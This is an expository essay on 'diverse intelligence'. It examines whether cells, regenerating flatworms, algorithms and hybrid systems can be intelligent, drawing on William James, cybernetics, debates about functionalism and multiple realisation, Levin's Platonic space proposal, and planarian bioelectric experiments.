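# Diverse intelligence: whether cells, algorithms and human-machine systems can be intelligent

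## What the thesis says and the terms it uses

Diverse intelligence is a field that studies problem-solving in things that have no brain or an unusual one, such as single cells, regenerating tissue, insect colonies, computer programs and robots with living parts. The field's thesis is that intelligence is flexible problem-solving, and that many materials besides nervous tissue can support it.

A comparison in William James's textbook *The Principles of Psychology* (1918; preface dated 1890) shows what "flexible" means here. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever and never pass round its edge. Romeo soon finds a way over a wall that separates him from Juliet. James explained that the filings follow a fixed path, and whether they arrive depends on accidents, while with the lover "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can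 change indefinitely. The field's working definition, which comes from this contrast, is that a system is intelligent to the extent that it reaches the same goal by different means when circumstances change.

Writers in the field often quote the definition as James's own words: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." Fields and Levin (2022) use the sentence as the epigraph to *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* and credit it to him. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, say only that it is "attributed to" him. Their caution is sensible, because the sentence does not appear in the chapter with the filings and Romeo. The closest line there is "Again the fixed end, the varying means!", which James writes about a frog that escapes from an upturned jar of water by swimming back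 down and around the rim, whereas air bubbles would stay trapped at the top.

The sentence is a fair paraphrase, but it leaves out that James was looking for the mark of "mentality". He held that an intelligent agent's idea of an end not yet realised helps to determine what the agent does. He also said that the useful results of plant growth and animal development may come from automatic mechanism, and that most people suppose they do. The field has adopted James's test, but one of its favourite examples of intelligence is animal development, where he was inclined to see mechanism.

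James described how one might run the test. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use its left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that a mere trigger mechanism would have left the right stump waving in the air (which, James noted, also happens sometimes), and that the switch of legs therefore showed a purpose. James reported their argument without saying whether he agreed. Researchers still use this design, in which they alter the machinery and see whether the result stays the same.

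### Goals without foresight

The field uses "goal" in an engineer's sense, which doesn't require anyone to have the goal in mind. This sense goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, and that the essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and organisms.

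"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object has a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense. Its movement is orderly and its maker had a purpose, but the clock doesn't move towards a final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does, because it uses negative feedback. Signals from the target show how far off the torpedo is, and the size of that error controls what it does next. The paper finds the same arrangement in a person lifting a glass of water, who selects a purpose and not a series of muscle contractions. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement, swings the glass in wider and wider arcs as it nears the mouth and spills the water, much as a badly damped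 machine overshoots its target.

A goal in this sense is just a state that the system tends to reach and return to despite disturbance. This takes most of the mystery out of goals, because the system responds to an error signal that exists now, not to a future event, and it need not know that it has a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was a vague phrase to use in a definition, but they thought the concept was worth keeping.

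Having a goal is not enough to make a system intelligent, however. A torpedo that only reduced its error would follow a dodging ship quite well, but it would run straight into a breakwater. That makes it closer to the iron filings, which move straight toward a magnet and stop at any barrier, than to Romeo, who would find a way around a wall to reach Juliet.

### Spaces, shapes and light cones

The torpedo cannot take a detour. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University in Massachusetts and the field's most prominent figure, illustrates the point in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) with a dog that must first walk away from something it wants in order to reach it on the far side of a fence. He therefore defines intelligence as how competently a system moves through a space towards desirable regions without getting stuck in local minima, places where every small step makes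 matters worse although a better place exists further off. The filings on the card are stuck in a local minimum, and so is a dog that stands barking at the fence.

A problem space consists of the states a system can be in, the moves between them, and the states that count as success. The space need not be physical. Fields and Levin require only a collection of states and some measure of how far apart they are. Their examples include an implanted insulin pump, which they describe as a simple robot. The pump stays in place in the body, but its states are physiological, its moves are doses, and success is blood sugar within the right range.

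Drawing a process as a path through some space helps an experimenter decide where to put a barrier in its way, but it doesn't show that the process is intelligent, because an observer can draw almost any process this way, including the movement of iron filings. Fields and Levin also acknowledge that the observer proposes the space, and that different observers may propose equally useful spaces for the same system.

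The most important space in Levin's own work is morphospace, whose states are possible body shapes. In a newt, eight to ten cells normally cooperate to form the ring of a kidney tubule seen in cross-section. Experimenters can make newt cells grow larger by giving them extra copies of the genome. Pezzulo and Levin describe how fewer of these larger cells form the ring, yet the tubule comes out the same. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself, leaving the channel in the middle. Signalling between many cells and bending one cell's internal skeleton are different mechanisms, but they produce the same anatomy. This closely resembles the example of Romeo's wall, except that the cells build the tubule differently from the start rather than after a failed first attempt.

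Goals also differ in size. Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the extent, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. (The name comes from relativity theory, where a light cone bounds the events that can affect, or be affected by, a given event.) A bacterium tracks the sugar concentration around it, while a person can work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a goal that outlasts the person. Levin notes that the cone does not measure how far a system can see or reach. A cone can also be large in space but small in time. Pezzulo and Levin suggest, for example, that a honeybee navigates over long distances but looks only a short way ahead in time. The diagram lays out such differences well, but it provides no method for finding out which goals a bacterium has.

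### Intelligence, cognition, agency, consciousness

The literature uses four terms that are easy to confuse. Cognition is the broadest of the functional ones. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, adopt a definition that covers all the processes involved in acquiring, storing and using information from the environment, and they conclude that all life engages in it. Bacteria that swim towards better surroundings meet this definition because they compare their chemical environment with what it was a moment earlier, which takes at least a short memory. Showing that a bacterium is intelligent in James's sense would require blocking its usual way of reaching those surroundings and seeing whether it found another.

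Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by one's own activity. In Levin's framework, its smallest unit is homeostasis, the loop by which a cell measures its state, compares it with a set point and corrects the difference. A system can therefore have agency with very little intelligence, as a homing torpedo does.

Consciousness means having experiences, so that it feels like something to be the system. The thesis is about intelligence and makes no claim about consciousness. Levin (2019) says so explicitly in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, an earlier statement of the light-cone idea, though he comments briefly on consciousness at the end. The 2022 paper mostly sets the subject aside but later proposes that sentience has its basis in goal-directed activity. Levin's wording sometimes blurs the distinction between intelligence and consciousness. He defines cells' "stress" and what a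 system "functionally" cares about by distance from a set point, but he also describes a stress signal as "unpleasant" to neighbouring cells, which no experiment on set points could establish.

James had already seen that behaviour would not settle the matter, because reflexes, half-voluntary acts and deliberate acts all suit their purposes. An outside observer who judges only by whether an act suits its purpose will find intelligence in all of them. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that feeling must guide even the lowest reflex, while others concluded that it contributes nothing to even the highest acts.

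### Who works on it

Three groups of researchers, with considerable overlap, do most of the research, and one of them is Levin's laboratory. Its 2022 framework, known as TAME after the initials of the paper's title, holds that cognitive capacities form a continuum, that no material or evolutionary history is privileged, and that researchers must determine by experiment how much agency to credit to a system. They do this by finding which way of treating the system gives the best prediction and control for the least effort. A pigeon, for example, is easier to train with rewards than by wiring up its neurons. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) describes the aim of the "emerging field of Diverse Intelligence" as a unifying theory of what all active agents have in common.

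Another group studies basal cognition, meaning sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in organisms or tissues without a nervous system (some members also include very simple nervous systems). It took shape at a workshop that Pamela Lyon and Fred Keijzer organised in Austria in June 2018, and a double issue of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* followed in 2021. The issue's opening essay, *Reframing cognition*, argued that the cognitive sciences should work as the rest of biology does and look to simpler organisms to help explain later ones. Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* credits Lyon with coining the name in 2018, but Lyon and Cheng have since found a use of it in 2016. Biologists were already writing about the behaviour of microbes as psychology in the 1880s and 1890s, until behaviourism and the limits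 of their microscopes ended the practice. Lyon and Cheng describe basal cognition as "a method, not a kind of cognition". The philosophers Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, who have some sympathy for the method, expect it to become a normal part of comparative research without bringing the revolution that some of its advocates predict (*On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, 2025).

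Collective intelligence is problem-solving by a group that its members could not achieve separately, and it has its own history of research in computer science, biology and the social sciences. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a report on a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, sets a fairly strict condition for it. The parts of the system must themselves have some agency, some intelligence or some ability to react to their surroundings, and this must be central to how the whole becomes intelligent. Having many interacting parts, as a computer has transistors, is not enough. Levin uses the term more broadly. He told Scientific American that "All intelligence is really collective intelligence," because every cognitive system has parts.

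Levin's laboratory ran many of the experiments on which the case for intelligent tissue rests, including work on flatworms that regrow their heads and on tadpoles with displaced faces. The same people therefore devised the framework, produced much of the evidence and interpreted it. The laboratory also has a commercial interest, declared in Levin's 2026 paper with Pezzulo, through a sponsored research agreement with Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work in AI inspired by biology but not modelled on the nervous system. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes replication by other laboratories more important than it would be in a field with many independent centres. Some of the best-known evidence, such as the work on slime moulds in Japan, Hungary and France, comes from other laboratories.

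### How much the thesis claims

People who say that intelligence does not need a brain may be making claims of very different strength. The weakest is that intelligence is possible outside brains. This follows if intelligence depends on how a system is organised and what it does, regardless of its substrate (the material in which the process runs). That idea is related to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role. Someone could accept this weakest claim and still think that nothing without a brain has yet shown anything that deserves to be called intelligence.

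A bolder claim is that intelligence already exists in cells and simple algorithms. Pezzulo and Levin make this claim about individual cells and even about the networks of genes that regulate one another inside them. Levin cites analyses in which models of such networks showed associative learning, meaning that they came to respond to one stimulus after it was paired with another. The claim is empirical and has to be argued case by case. Some of the sceptics whom Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims discuss doubt that "learning" in an organism without neurons is even remotely what psychologists study under that name. Others point out that the same mathematical model can fit a bacterium and an animal without showing that the two are related in any way that matters.

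The boldest claim is that intelligence is present to some degree almost everywhere. Levin comes close to it when he writes that "a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics". His main argument is from continuity: every human being began as a single egg cell, embryologists have found no moment at which chemistry gives way to mind, and engineers can now build hybrids that fall between any two cases we try to separate. This continuity is plausible, but it doesn't show that intelligence is present almost everywhere, because a property can appear gradually where there was none before, as daylight does after midnight.

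Levin's practical test counts against the boldest claim. He declines to say that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of thermos cognition predicts the flask's behaviour better than thermodynamics does. Most physical systems would fail this test too. He also allows that researchers can pursue his biological hypotheses without accepting the "minds everywhere" part of the framework. The claim about cells can therefore be judged on its own evidence. Supporting the claim about what is possible takes hardly any experiments, only a good reason to think that the material does not matter.

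## Why the material might not matter

The argument that intelligence does not depend on its substrate has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Whether a system is intelligent depends on what it does.
2. Physically different mechanisms can do the same thing.
3. So nobody can rule out a material in advance.

Premise 1 comes from the field's working definition, James's fixed end and varying means, which mentions no material. Premise 2 generalises from familiar cases, such as the pendulum and the quartz crystal, which both keep time. The conclusion allows that some materials may be too slow or too unstable for intelligence, just as butter is too soft for a corkscrew, even though corkscrews come in many designs. It only requires anyone who excludes a material to name something the material can't do, and pointing out that it isn't a brain is not enough.

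The conclusion is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't establish whether any actual cell or program is intelligent. Similarly, engineers can make aluminium into an aircraft that flies, but this doesn't mean that an aluminium saucepan can fly.

### Where the premises come from

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes, just as water is H2O. Hilary Putnam disagreed and proposed in *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, one identified by its role: what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other states. He made this precise with a machine table, which lists the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of internal state and sensory input. The table specifies the states only through these probabilities, so organisms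 that are physically quite different inside could share the same table.

Putnam's main argument was that the brain-process theory depends on a claim about animals that is probably false. A defender of the theory has to find one physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The defender then has to do the same for every other psychological state. The theory would be false if even one state, such as hunger, had one physical basis in mammals and another in octopuses. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a case exists. He admitted that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which are almost identical although they evolved from different kinds of cells.

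Multiple realisation is the philosophical term for physically different mechanisms carrying out the same function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the idea to every science above fundamental physics. Coins, banknotes and bank transfers have little in common physically, but economists can state laws about money that cover them all. Researchers in diverse intelligence similarly hope to find laws of problem-solving that cover both cells and robots.

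Putnam later abandoned his theory. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, explain that by 1988 he had concluded that any physical system can realise any finite automaton if its physical states are suitably matched to the automaton's states. A stone would then realise every program, so realising the right one would not distinguish a brain from a stone. Most functionalists now define mental states by their causes and effects, which considerably restricts the matching. Experiments that block a system's usual route give diverse intelligence a similar protection, because they test whether the system actually gets round the obstacle. A stone will not get round a fence, even if an observer can match its states to a program for doing so.

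### Embryos and ion channels

Levin also argues from biology that an embryo's growth has no obvious step at which chemistry becomes mind. He told Thought Economics that development and evolution make a continuum "the null hypothesis", the thing to assume until someone shows otherwise. Other researchers do draw a boundary. According to *Cognition spaces* (2026), they hold that a system without certain features, such as a nervous system or the use of symbols, is not genuinely cognitive, however complex its behaviour.

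An egg and an adult can differ in intelligence even if no sharp line separates them, since intelligence could develop gradually. It could also appear suddenly, because gradual causes can have sudden effects, as when steadily cooling water freezes. The smooth growth of an embryo is therefore compatible with some intelligence in the egg, with none until much later, or with a fairly abrupt start when neurons first form working circuits. Only experiments on what the cells can do at each stage could show which is right.

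The embryo argument is also limited because an embryo consists of living cells from beginning to end, so its growth provides no evidence about silicon. Levin fills the gap with hybrids of living and artificial parts, but a continuous series of hybrids would not show that intelligence survives throughout the series. If a mechanic replaced the parts of a car with wooden copies, one at a time, the car would stop running at some point.

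Levin also argues that brains use parts that are much older than brains. Ion channels are pores in a cell's membrane that let charged atoms through, and electrical synapses pass current directly from one cell to the next. Neurons depend on both, but *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* points out that both are ancient and found throughout the body. Electrical networks of ordinary cells help guide an embryo towards the right anatomy before it has any nerves.

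This is a good reason to look for memory and decision-making in skin or muscle, but a weaker reason to expect to find them there. Heart muscle, for example, uses its ion channels and the electrical connections between its cells to beat in time. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims draw a similar warning from the history of developmental biology. In the 1980s biologists discovered that very different animals share the *Hox* genes, which help to lay out the body from head to tail. They then had to explain why animals that share these genes, such as the coconut crab and the star-nosed mole, look so different.

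The argument from shared parts also fits oddly with the argument from function, though the two don't contradict each other. If skin cells are promising because they contain the same ion channels as neurons, then their material is part of what makes them promising. A computer program has no ion channels, so the argument from shared parts helps only the case for living tissue, and the case for machines has to rest on function alone.

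### Is multiple realisation common?

Polger and Shapiro argue against premise 2. They think philosophers find multiple realisation obvious because of an analogy with computers, in which thinking is a kind of software and so could run on many machines. But thinking may only resemble computing. We can describe digestion as a function that turns undigested food into digested food, yet nobody believes a stomach is a computer. A description that leaves out physical detail also doesn't prove that many mechanisms could fit it. Physicists leave out most of the detail when they describe a ball rolling down a slope, and they don't draw that conclusion. Some philosophers, such as Gualtiero Piccinini, define computation as independent of its medium, but Polger and Shapiro think this definition assumes the conclusion.

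The evidence is also less clear than it once looked. In a famous experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see. Two kinds of brain tissue seemed to perform the same function. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics replied that the function was not quite the same, because the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that the mechanism was not so different, because their hearing cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected more generally in 1999 that such comparisons describe brains in finer detail than mental states. Human and octopus brains look alike if we describe them as loosely as we describe pain, and human and octopus pain probably differ if we describe pain as finely as anatomists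 describe brains.

Polger and Shapiro conclude only that nobody should take multiple realisation for granted. Much of their case concerns the inference from computation to multiple realisation, which a defender of diverse intelligence need not make. Piccinini notes that many devices can catch mice, but that catching mice is not medium-independent, because every device has to deal with actual mice. Either several cells or one bent cell can form a newt kidney tubule, which looks like a sound case of multiple realisation, though of a shape rather than a thought. Bechtel and Mundale's complaint is harder to answer, because "solving problems" is such a loose description that a bacterium and a chess program can both satisfy it while having almost nothing else in common.

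### Function limits the choice of material

The philosopher Rosa Cao accepts functionalism but thinks it leaves far less freedom in what a mind can be made of than Putnam supposed. In a popular thought experiment, a version of which Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1980, someone replaces your neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. You would presumably go on talking just as before. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao asks how much such a chip would have to do.

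A neuron does more than fire or stay silent. It responds to substances that spread through the surrounding tissue, such as the gas nitric oxide, and to neighbouring support cells called astrocytes, which help to regulate its connections. Its own activity changes how it will respond later. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal between them, so the chip's designer would have to account for both roles. Speed matters too, because behaving like a person includes reacting quickly. A computer could simulate all this chemistry in theory, but simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. The more of this activity one counts as part of the neuron's function, the fewer things other than a neuron could perform that function.

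Cao sets conscious experience aside and writes only about functional organisation, so this objection applies to intelligence. It is strongest against the idea of copying a whole human mind into another material. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, and counts some artificial neural networks as relatively successful alternative realisations of narrow capacities. That leaves plenty of room for diverse intelligence, since researchers in the field need a flatworm's tail only to solve some problem of its own, not to duplicate a brain.

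Cao also raises a more troublesome objection, that some arguments for multiple realisability confuse an answer with the process that produced it. These arguments claim that problem-solving must be multiply realisable because an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it. But a chess move counts in any format because we can translate it, which doesn't tell us how the player found it. Researchers in diverse intelligence can answer that they look beyond single results to how a system copes when someone blocks its way. Still, two systems might both cope through processes that have nothing in common. Anyone who thinks that intelligence is one particular kind of process will reject premise 1, and no experiment on flexible behaviour will change that, because the disagreement is about what "intelligence" should mean.

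### Ancestry

Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, objects on evolutionary grounds. Biologists distinguish a character, a trait that persists along a line of descent, from the form it takes in a particular species. A human upper canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk are the same character, however different they look. The eyes of flies and mammals do the same job but are different characters. Figdor argues that cognitive abilities are evolved traits too, so similar behaviour is not enough to show that two species have the same ability. Since functions evolve along with the structures that perform them, only a functionalism in which the substrate matters fits with evolution.

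Figdor's main example is basal cognition. Its advocates define decision-making as combining information from several sources and acting on it, usually towards some goal. Bacteria, plants and people can all meet this definition. To show that they share one ability in her sense, the advocates would have to argue that it existed in the last common ancestor of all life, and that it stayed the same when cells became more complex and when they joined into bodies. They could say instead that complex cells evolved their own version. But then structure would begin to matter, and the more it mattered, the less "basal" basal cognition would be. Figdor calls this a challenge, not a refutation.

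In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) want to break the deadlock in what they call the "cognition wars" by measuring intelligence as search efficiency, or how much less effort a system's search takes than a random walk would. This measure doesn't depend on ancestry, so a researcher could use it to compare a worm with a robot. But it is only a partial answer to Figdor, because it can rank two systems without showing that they have the same ability. We can time bats and bees to find out which fly faster, but that wouldn't show whether their wings are the same organ.

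Figdor (2024), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, describes three ways of thinking about cognition, which take humans, cybernetics or evolutionary descent as their standard, and accepts that each can support a valid research programme. The comparison of worms and robots belongs to cybernetics and doesn't require any claim about common ancestry. Figdor's objection therefore weakens the argument from ion channels, which is a claim about descent, more than the argument from function. It also gives no reason to exclude machines, which have no evolutionary ancestry to compare.

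### Living matter

Others hold that a mind needs a metabolism, the chemical activity by which a living thing maintains itself. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that computation is a description observers apply to a machine, which depends on how they choose to divide up the machine's physical states. They compare treating computation as part of the machine itself to mistaking a map for the territory, and cite John Searle's remark that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. They say that putting the program in a robot doesn't help, because the sensors turn the world into numbers before the program processes it.

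Their conclusion is about consciousness, and they leave open that something artificial could be conscious if it had the right physical organisation. The conclusion doesn't apply to intelligence in this field's sense, because a program that steers a robot round a fence gets a real robot to the other side, whereas a simulated storm makes nobody wet.

One part of the argument might carry over to intelligence. A cell dies if its processes fail, so it has something at stake, whereas a thermostat's set point matters only to the people in the room. Someone could insist that intelligence requires goals of one's own in this stronger sense, which would exclude today's computers. The field's engineering definition of "goal" omits this requirement, but that is a choice of definition and doesn't prove the requirement wrong. Cao's point about metabolism is a separate one that does concern intelligence,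 because in Cao's account the brain's chemistry is part of how the brain does its work.

### Patterns from outside the physical world

Levin has recently gone much further than these arguments require. In *Ingressing Minds*, published in the journal *Philosophies* in September, Levin (2026) argues that non-physical patterns help to shape bodies and minds. He places these patterns in a "Platonic space", after Plato's theory that physical things reflect ideal forms, and calls their entry into the physical world "ingression". He proposes that some patterns are static, like mathematical truths, while others are active enough to count as minds. In his view, the mind is related to the body as mathematical facts are related to physics, and both living things and machines receive the patterns.

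The reasoning starts from mathematics. Levin (2026), in *A short argument on Platonic Space*, points out that there are facts that the tools of physics cannot find, such as the distribution of the prime numbers. No university could close its mathematics department and hope that the physicists would discover them. No change to the physical constants at the Big Bang would have altered them either. Evolution nevertheless makes use of such facts, and doesn't have to pay for them. Levin then extends the idea from mathematics to anatomy and behaviour. Engineered organisms have shapes and habits although natural selection never worked on anything like them, and he asks where these come from. (He denies that such organisms are his only reason.)

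Many philosophers would accept that mathematical truths are neither physical nor invented. The claim that some things of the same sort are minds that act on bodies goes much further. In a separate essay, *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin argues that the patterns are causes because changing them would have changed what happens. But he also holds that nothing, not even a different Big Bang, could change a mathematical truth, so it is unclear how this test could apply. Engineered organisms don't obviously require the hypothesis either. Their cells bring inherited machinery into a new situation, where it may do new things that were never selected for. As long as a system's physical organisation and surroundings determine what it does, Levin's explanation and the one based on inherited machinery predict the same behaviour.

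The original thesis does not depend on Platonic space. Neither premise mentions non-physical patterns, and *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, which Levin co-wrote, bases its case for substrate independence on how systems represent their situation and correct errors. Functionalism is neutral on whether anything non-physical exists. Putnam remarked that a body with a soul, if there were such a thing, could be an automaton of the kind he described. Experimental evidence that cells solve problems would therefore not confirm Platonic space, and it would be unaffected if Platonic space turned out to be a mistake.

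Levin knew the idea would be unwelcome. In *Platonic space* (2025), a blog post about an early version of the paper, he called some of its ideas speculative and "very much in flux". He also wrote that he had thought about the shortcomings of physicalism, the view that everything is physical, for some forty years before discussing them publicly in 2025. That autumn he and his colleague Hananel Hazan began an online symposium on Platonic space for speakers from several disciplines. His earlier framework already had critics among those who hold that organisms are not machines. In *Some philosophical implications of Michael Levin's new paradigm biology*, Segall (2024) discusses a "caustic critique" by the systems biologist Johannes Jaeger, "Why TAME is lame".

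The journal article provoked a stronger reaction. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) quotes Levin's comment on X that, of all his unpopular positions, this one "has by far generated the most pushback". He apologised to collaborators and colleagues "for any shrapnel". Readers who dislike the metaphysics may now also distrust joint experiments that do not depend on it.

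## Cell collectives: regenerating flatworms, frog embryos and biobots

When a planarian, a freshwater flatworm about a centimetre long, loses its head and tail, the remaining trunk grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back, and then stops growing. The cells at both wounds have the same genes, so something else must make one wound produce a head and the other a tail. Levin's laboratory has worked for two decades on the hypothesis that the cause is partly electrical. It has extended the work to frogs and to small moving clusters of cells called biobots.

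### How voltage can carry a pattern

Every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Pumps in the membrane move charged atoms such as potassium and sodium in or out, and ion channels let some leak back, which usually leaves the inside negative compared with the outside. A cell depolarises when its inside becomes less negative and hyperpolarises when it becomes more negative.

Neighbouring cells share their voltages through electrical synapses, also called gap junctions. Cells connected by open junctions tend towards the same voltage, so a tissue can contain a depolarised region next to a hyperpolarised one, with a boundary that depends partly on which junctions are open. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, points out that many channels and gap junctions respond to voltage. The voltage pattern therefore affects the channels and junctions that maintain it, and this feedback can keep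 the pattern in place after its original cause has gone.

A voltage pattern can guide growth only by affecting which genes the cells use, and biologists know some of the genes involved. In planarians, a signalling system called Wnt promotes tails and suppresses heads. If experimenters silence *wnt1* or *β-catenin*, two genes in this system, a head grows where the tail should be. But *wnt1* becomes active at both wounds of a trunk fragment, so it can't explain why the two ends differ. The earliest known genetic difference between them is in *notum*, a gene that inhibits Wnt and becomes active at the front wound about six hours after the cut.

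Durant, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals*, looked for an earlier cause by depolarising the injured tissue during the first three hours after amputation. They confirmed that the drugs had then washed out. By six hours gene activity had changed, and the treatment led to worms with two heads. Voltage can therefore act before the first known genetic difference appears. The review *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes opposite effects from opposite changes in voltage: a depolarising treatment produces two-headed worms, and a hyperpolarising drug produces headless ones.

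### Worms that regrow two heads

In 2005 Nogi and Levin reported that closing gap junctions could give a planarian a head at each end. Oviedo and colleagues found in 2010 that the change could last. They used octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions and leaves the worm's tissues within a day. When they later cut the two-headed worms in plain water, the worms grew two heads again. Silencing three gap-junction genes also produced two-headed worms, so the result was probably not a side effect of octanol. *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* discusses the cross-shaped worms with four heads that Oviedo's team also produced.

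Octanol gives only some worms a second head. In 2017 Durant, Morokuma and colleagues examined the worms that looked unaffected, in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*. They kept trunk fragments from genetically identical worms in octanol for three days, then in spring water. Three weeks after the cut, about 25% of the worms had two heads, 72% looked normal and about 3% had irregular shapes without eyes. The team cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, as much as eight weeks after the first amputation, and 23% of 155 grew two heads. Further rounds of cutting gave about the same proportion. The treatment had therefore changed some of the animals that experimenters usually assume are unaffected. All 100 of the two-headed worms that were cut again regrew both heads, and they went on doing so after repeated cuts over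 several months, until they were too small to cut.

The normal-looking worms are the main reason to say that a planarian stores a target. Durant and colleagues call the anatomy at which regrowth stops the "target morphology". An ordinary worm's target matches its existing anatomy, so regeneration might simply restore that anatomy. But a worm from the octanol experiment that has one head and an ordinary tail may grow two heads after the next cut. Its visible anatomy can't explain that, so something less visible must have changed.

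These worms matched untreated ones in their head tissue, the distribution of their stem cells, and the activity of an early head gene and a tail gene. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that untreated worms were more depolarised at the head end than at the tail, whereas the altered worms had a second depolarised region near the tail. The researchers then cut two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, a drug that hyperpolarises the tissue. Of 102 worms, 34% grew a single head, and they kept growing just one through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 controls stayed two-headed. When the researchers gave the drug to normal-looking altered worms after a cut, only 1% grew two heads. This is good evidence that voltage affects how many heads a worm grows.

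It is less certain whether the worm also stores its target as voltage. The dye showed only the outermost layers of cells. The measurements came only from altered worms that went on to grow two heads, so they don't show whether the worms that regrew one head had the same pattern. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, a 2016 review, had listed gene activity and chromatin (the packaging of DNA) as other places the difference might lie, and Durant and colleagues accept that other mechanisms probably contribute. The trunk fragments also contain nerve cords, and drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters can produce two-headed or headless worms, so the experiments don't show what tissue can do without neurons.

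The one-headed worms also store something less definite than a plan for two heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin call the voltage pattern a "counterfactual representation" because it concerns the body the worm would build if cut. But about three-quarters of the altered worms regrow one head. Durant and colleagues found that even two pieces of the same fragment could develop differently, and they compare the process to a coin toss. In their model, a body-wide signal suppresses this randomness in ordinary worms but breaks down in the altered ones. If the model is right, the one-headed worms have a damaged memory rather than a new one. The two-headed worms, which regrow two heads every time, are a better example of a stored alternative body plan.

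*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015) reports that after decapitation and treatment with octanol, some worms of another planarian species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, grew heads resembling those of three other species. The shape of the brain also changed, although the worms' genes stayed the same.

In James's terms, these experiments all concern the fixed end, not the varying means. They show that experimenters can change the state a worm returns to, which is good evidence that the worm has a goal in the control sense. To test for intelligence, experimenters have to keep the goal the same and block the usual way of reaching it.

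### Heads that tolerate barium

In 2019, Emmons-Bell and colleagues from Levin's laboratory put planarians in a solution of barium, which blocks the potassium channels that cells, especially neurons, need to control their voltage. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. The worms stayed in the barium. A bud of new tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 they had complete heads that tolerated the barium. After 30 days in fresh water, the tolerance had disappeared, and another dose of barium destroyed the new heads within 24 hours. This shows that the adaptation was not a permanent genetic change.

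The goal in this case is a working head, the obstacle is the blocked channels, and the alternative means is a different way of controlling ions. The team measured transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of active genes, and found that 1.98% of them had changed in the tolerant heads. One came from the gene for the ion channel TRPMα, which had become active in the new heads. A drug that inhibits TRPM channels removed the tolerance, so this channel probably contributes to it.

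Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) presents the result as a solution to an "entirely novel" problem, which the worms reached by adjusting a very small number of genes. Pezzulo and Levin write of "just a handful". Although 1.98% is a small share, it comes to about 2,700 transcripts, which is many more than a handful. Barium may be new to planarians, but it isn't necessarily a new kind of problem. Their ancestors must have met other substances that upset the balance of ions in their cells, and a general defence against those might also work against barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin compute a very high search efficiency by comparing the worms with cells that try combinations of genes at random, but worms with an inherited defence wouldn't need to try combinations.

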